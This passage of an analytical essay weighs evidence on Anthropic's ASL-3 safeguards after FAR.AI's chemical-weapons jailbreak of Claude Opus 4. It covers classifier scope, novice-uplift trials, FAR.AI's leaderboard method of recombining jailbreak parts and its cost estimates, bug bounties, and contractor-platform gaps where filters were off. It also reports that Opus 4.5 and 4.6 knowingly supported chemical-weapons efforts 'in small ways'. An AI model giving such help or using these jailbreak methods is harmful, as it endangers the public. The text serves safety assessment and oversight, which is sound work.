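Four disagreements lie behind the competing verdicts:

- On scope, the critics judge ASL-3 by the CBRN protection in Anthropic's main text, and its defenders by the footnote. More testing of Opus 4 cannot settle this, because it is a dispute about what Anthropic promised.
- They also differ on how useful jailbroken output is. If a novice could act on it, one successful session may be enough to do harm. If it contains errors that only an expert would notice, even a working jailbreak may be of little help.
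- The effort needed matters in two ways: how long a skilled person takes to find a jailbreak, and how much of that work they have to repeat for the next question. Habryka's ten hours is an estimate of the first. Anthropic's case depends more on the second.
- The value of detection and repair depends on their speed. Anthropic has to notice an attacker, or close the gap, before they have what they need, and that could take them months or a single afternoon.

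## What later evidence says about the disputed points

### Whether the classifiers came to cover chemical weapons

Nine months after FAR.AI's test, Anthropic still had not made clear whether its classifiers covered chemical weapons. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) reviewed the ASL-3 safeguards at length but said only that Anthropic had trained the classifiers to target "relevant uses of concern". The chapters on chemical and biological weapons gave no date for extending the classifiers to chemistry.

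Other details in the February report support both sides. Anthropic had replaced "CBRN" with "CB", for chemical and biological, because it thought a model's knowledge could speed up work on those weapons most, whereas radiological and nuclear weapons depend more on access to materials. It also paid outside firms to search for jailbreaks relevant to both chemical and biological weapons. But the eight questions in its bug bounty were all biological, and so was every test in its summary of the models' "chemical and biological weapons capabilities".

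Anthropic later explained its priorities more fully than it had in the launch footnote. It argued that chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, giving others a chance to detect them first, while a pathogen could start a pandemic. That is a good reason to begin with biology, but it leaves unclear what protection applies to chemistry.

Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. The Next Web described the classifiers in the report as meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Mowshowitz, in his review *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), titled the relevant section "Biological and Technically Also Chemical Weapons Production". Neither account gives a date when the classifiers began to cover chemical weapons.

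Anthropic was more open about nuclear weapons. With the US Department of Energy, it built a separate classifier that told worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests, and applied it to Claude's traffic. Anthropic described this as part of its system for identifying misuse, so the classifier may not block answers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's account of a later redesign, still uses the broad label CBRN for the danger. Looking back on the launch elsewhere, Anthropic called biological weapons "a major initial focus" of its safety measures, a weaker claim than the footnote's "exclusively".

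The best public evidence that Anthropic has narrowed the gap in its chemical-weapons safeguards comes from FAR.AI. In July 2026 it tested Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, with attacks that sought help with chemical weapons, among other things. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the model withstood all of them. Fable 5 evidently had some effective protection against chemical misuse, but the result doesn't show whether it came from classifiers or better refusal training.

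The same tests support Gleave's explanation that developers began with biology partly because harmless questions are easier to tell from dangerous ones in that field. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he added that BioTIER, SecureBio's scheme for grading biological questions by risk, helps developers make this distinction. Developers can also tolerate blocking some harmless questions. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, and it treated this as a biology question and passed him to another model.

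xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted attacks involving biological weapons notably better than those involving chemical, radiological, nuclear or explosive ones. Both developers apparently knew how to harden a model but had not done so equally in every field. Because these rivals also put biology first, Anthropic is less likely to have drawn its boundary to excuse weak chemical safeguards.

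Claude's own refusals also remained imperfect on chemical weapons. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) covered new evaluations of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic had released under ASL-3. In some settings where the models operated a computer, they were more susceptible to misuse, and Anthropic reported that they had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". Anthropic included the finding in a report on harm that models might cause largely on their own, a risk it rated as low but not negligible.

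This is evidence about what the models would do, and "small ways" gives little idea of how much closer the help would have brought anyone to a weapon. It matters because refusal training was one of the few protections Anthropic described for chemistry when it launched Opus 4, and nine months later its own testers still found settings in which that training partly failed.

### Whether jailbroken answers help a novice

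In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic had described a trial in which eight novices with a jailbroken model did no better at planning how to acquire a virus than eight with internet search. The appendix gives further reasons to take the result seriously. Anthropic gave the jailbreak group three days and the internet group two, because of technical problems at the start, and its staff helped anyone whose jailbreaking tool returned errors. Staff also confirmed that the tool could get the model to answer virology questions. People with extensive biosecurity experience then graded the plans against a rubric written beforehand.

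The extra day should have helped the jailbreak group, unless the technical problems took up as much time. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had badly degraded the model. That is plausible, but the trial cannot separate the effect of worse answers from the effect of an awkward tool.

Later research makes it risky to rely on jailbreaks degrading a model's answers. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Kristina Nikolić, Florian Tramèr and colleagues trained a model to refuse mathematics and found that jailbreaking it could cut its accuracy by as much as 92%. Daniel Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic later found that this loss had almost vanished in newer leading models. In February 2026 Anthropic still cited the loss of quality as a reason for reassurance, though it acknowledged that it had done only limited testing. If Zhu's result also holds for dangerous subjects, that reassurance no longer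 applies to the newest models, though it may still have applied to Opus 4.

Even a perfect jailbreak would give an attacker no more help than the unguarded model could provide. For Opus 4, that help was considerable but flawed. Anthropic reported in February that every participant hit critical failures in the trial where people with the unguarded model scored 63%. Specialists from Deloitte who questioned the model found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a biological weapon, but also made errors that would stop many attackers from succeeding.

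Participants in both of Anthropic's trials only wrote plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is especially relevant to the dispute over FAR.AI's test because the models dated from mid-2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4. It was also close to the experiment that *We Need a Baseline for LLM-Aided Experiments* had called for, though in biology.

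The result supports those who doubt that detailed text is enough to make a novice competent. The models may still have helped, because a trial of this size can miss a moderate benefit. The result is also weak evidence about later models. By February 2026, the best scores by Anthropic's models on the company's two long virology tasks were about 0.9, while Opus 4 had passed the 0.8 mark on only one of them.

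People also disagree about how much help should cause alarm. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's August report cited a study of 2025 models that put uplift at 1.42 times. He was not very worried by a figure like that, since he expects AI to speed up almost all mental work. He was more worried about models that let people do things they otherwise could not. He also thought a single conversation could matter a great deal if an attacker had only one or two gaps in their knowledge.

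None of these trials measured how useful FAR.AI's chemical output would be to an attacker. Growing and handling a virus takes different practical skills from making and handling a toxic chemical, so a model might help more with one than the other. The standard for success differs too. An attacker hoping to start a pandemic needs a pathogen that spreads, and a plan with one critical failure may achieve nothing. A partly successful chemical plan could still do serious harm, because a chemical attack can kill people without reaching the catastrophic scale that most concerns Anthropic.

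Anthropic acknowledged in February that it remained significantly uncertain about the risk from Opus 4 itself. It does not know how skilled likely attackers are, and experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to learn from text. Its tests also use safer substitutes for the dangerous tasks. All three problems also apply to chemistry, where Anthropic has published much less evidence.

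### How much effort a jailbreak takes

FAR.AI built its AI Security Leaderboard to compare the safeguards of leading models under the same conditions. It broke existing jailbreaks into parts, then used an automated toolkit to recombine the parts into new attacks. The Cognitive Revolution reported roughly 1,500 combinations, some random and others chosen with help from an in-house expert. FAR.AI used these to send several hundred thousand prompts to four commercial models.

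In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI defined a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. An answer counted as a success only if the model really complied, addressed the attacker's goal and covered enough of the points on a prepared list. The three-quarters threshold is lower than the one in Anthropic's public challenge, which required acceptable answers to all eight questions.

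FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The cost depends on the price of each attempt and how often an attempt works. If testing one combination cost $2 and one in 50 worked, an attacker choosing at random would expect to spend about $100. If no combination works, the tester can only estimate a minimum cost.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its approach would probably cost more than $14,000. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for one covering only cyberattacks. Developing an attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes.

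FAR.AI has an interest in breaking leading models, so its failure to break Anthropic's Fable 5 is fairly convincing evidence that the model resists known methods. However, FAR.AI deliberately made the test easy to pass by holding back some of its attacks and excluding adaptive ones, in which the attacker studies each refusal and changes the next attempt. For some models, using expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

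The $14,000 cannot be compared directly with McKenzie's six hours in 2025. At $100 an hour, his time would have cost $600, but that would not make Fable 5 more than 20 times as secure as Opus 4. McKenzie was skilled and could learn from the model's responses, and he drew on research not counted in the six hours. The leaderboard's figure covers the cost of using the models in a largely automated search that could not adapt. McKenzie also sought help with one weapon and did not have to meet the 75% standard.

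Gleave's own estimate is a better comparison. According to the list of topics for his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. FAR.AI's two earlier bypasses took six hours and 40 person-hours, so weeks would mean the safeguards had clearly improved, and would contradict Habryka's ten-hour estimate. But Gleave's figure is an expert's judgment, and FAR.AI has not published a timed repeat of the 2025 test.

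Better safeguards on Claude do not necessarily stop an attacker, who can try another model. FAR.AI argued that security across the industry depends greatly on the least secure leading models that people can access. In July 2026, someone looking for chemical weapons advice could switch from Fable 5 to Grok 4.5 and find a jailbreak for the price of a restaurant meal. They could also use a model with downloadable weights. FAR.AI left these models out of the first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard, but Gleave said FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break one.

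Switching models still hinders an attacker if the weaker model gives worse advice, and it gives others more chances to notice the attacker. The leaderboard measures how hard it is to get an answer, not how much danger remains after an attacker changes models. Its results show that Anthropic could greatly improve its own safeguards without making chemical weapons advice much harder to get.

### Whether Anthropic finds and fixes jailbreaks in time

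Anthropic did better on publicly known jailbreaks than it had forecast. It had expected highly effective universal ones to be available up to 10 to 20% of the time, or four to eight weeks of the nine months to February 2026, but reported that it knew of none. Outsiders can partly check this by searching for public jailbreaks, and even Habryka knew of no easily developed universal one.

Private jailbreaks are much harder to count. Anthropic's contractors had tried to get into private online spaces and found no universal jailbreaks, but the company acknowledged that they might not have reached the right places. Its bug bounty now paid up to $45,000 and had averaged more than 100 active participants a month. Participants and outside red-teamers did find jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent.

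Those fixes took longer than Anthropic had hoped. It didn't say how long, so outsiders can't compare the time with the one to ten days it had described in 2025 as often achievable. Slow fixes would weaken the argument that an attacker whose project takes months will probably lose a jailbreak partway through. Anthropic said it was working on faster fixes and would return to the subject in its next report.

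Government testers in the United States and Britain have also found universal jailbreaks, including one that an automated system refined from a less effective attack. Anthropic said it used their findings to improve its safeguards. In his review of the August report, Mowshowitz wrote that the UK AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, and doubted that even the institute was near the limit of what was possible. In February, Anthropic had reasoned that attackers were unlikely to find good private jailbreaks because extensive red-teaming had found only a limited number. That argument is weaker if one group of testers can find many jailbreaks that the others miss.

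By February, Anthropic had also "de-emphasized" offline monitoring for attackers because the results had not been useful enough to act on. That weakens Mowshowitz's argument that repeated questions expose an attacker, since a person or system has to notice them. Anthropic redacted an entire section on its safeguards, so it may have other ways of noticing them that the public cannot judge.

The most serious failure that Anthropic has disclosed came from a setting meant for internal use, not from a jailbreak. The setting turned off both the blocking and the logging. The Next Web reported that the biology filters were off on Anthropic's contractor platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, and that about 50,000 people held some 133 million exchanges with its models in that time. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors that supplied these workers.

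Anthropic then had a model search the old conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a sample of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That makes serious harm unlikely, but the gap had lasted 11 months. In February, Anthropic had described regular tests to check that its classifiers worked the same way on its own service and on Amazon's and Google's. It had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

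In a second incident on those platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including a powerful one running without biology blocking. Access stayed open for several weeks because Anthropic did not know about it. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, which was also how it had learned of FAR.AI's biology bypass.

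Mowshowitz concluded from the missing filters that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there was a good chance they had bypassed them without a jailbreak. Some users can bypass them legitimately. Anthropic had granted up to 10,000 exemptions to one life sciences company and others to a few hundred people. It also offered a version for US government users with security clearances. Tests of the live classifiers don't show whether an attacker could exploit this access.

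Independent review could make Anthropic's claims easier to trust. According to Anthropic, the RSP has since April 2026 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request an outside review of a risk report. The Next Web reported that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. Still, that report included embarrassing details that outsiders were unlikely to discover, which is some evidence that Anthropic was not publishing only good news.

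### What outsiders can report

The Anthropic bug bounty described in February required independent jailbreakers to sign a non-disclosure agreement and use their special accounts only on the eight biological questions. The agreement helps keep dangerous methods private, but it also makes the public depend on Anthropic for news of what participants find. Someone with a chemical jailbreak like FAR.AI's could still report it to the company's general safety address, but it would not qualify for the bounty.

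Researchers and developers also lack a common way to say how serious a jailbreak is. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI had reported what it considered a severe universal jailbreak to one developer, which replied that the problem was not on its roadmap. Another developer treated the same kind of output as a top priority.

In 2026, Anthropic published a draft framework for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, partly so that companies and governments could discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. It also invited researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Because the draft was written for cybersecurity, it doesn't provide an agreed way to rate the chemical-weapons guidance that FAR.AI extracted from Opus 4.
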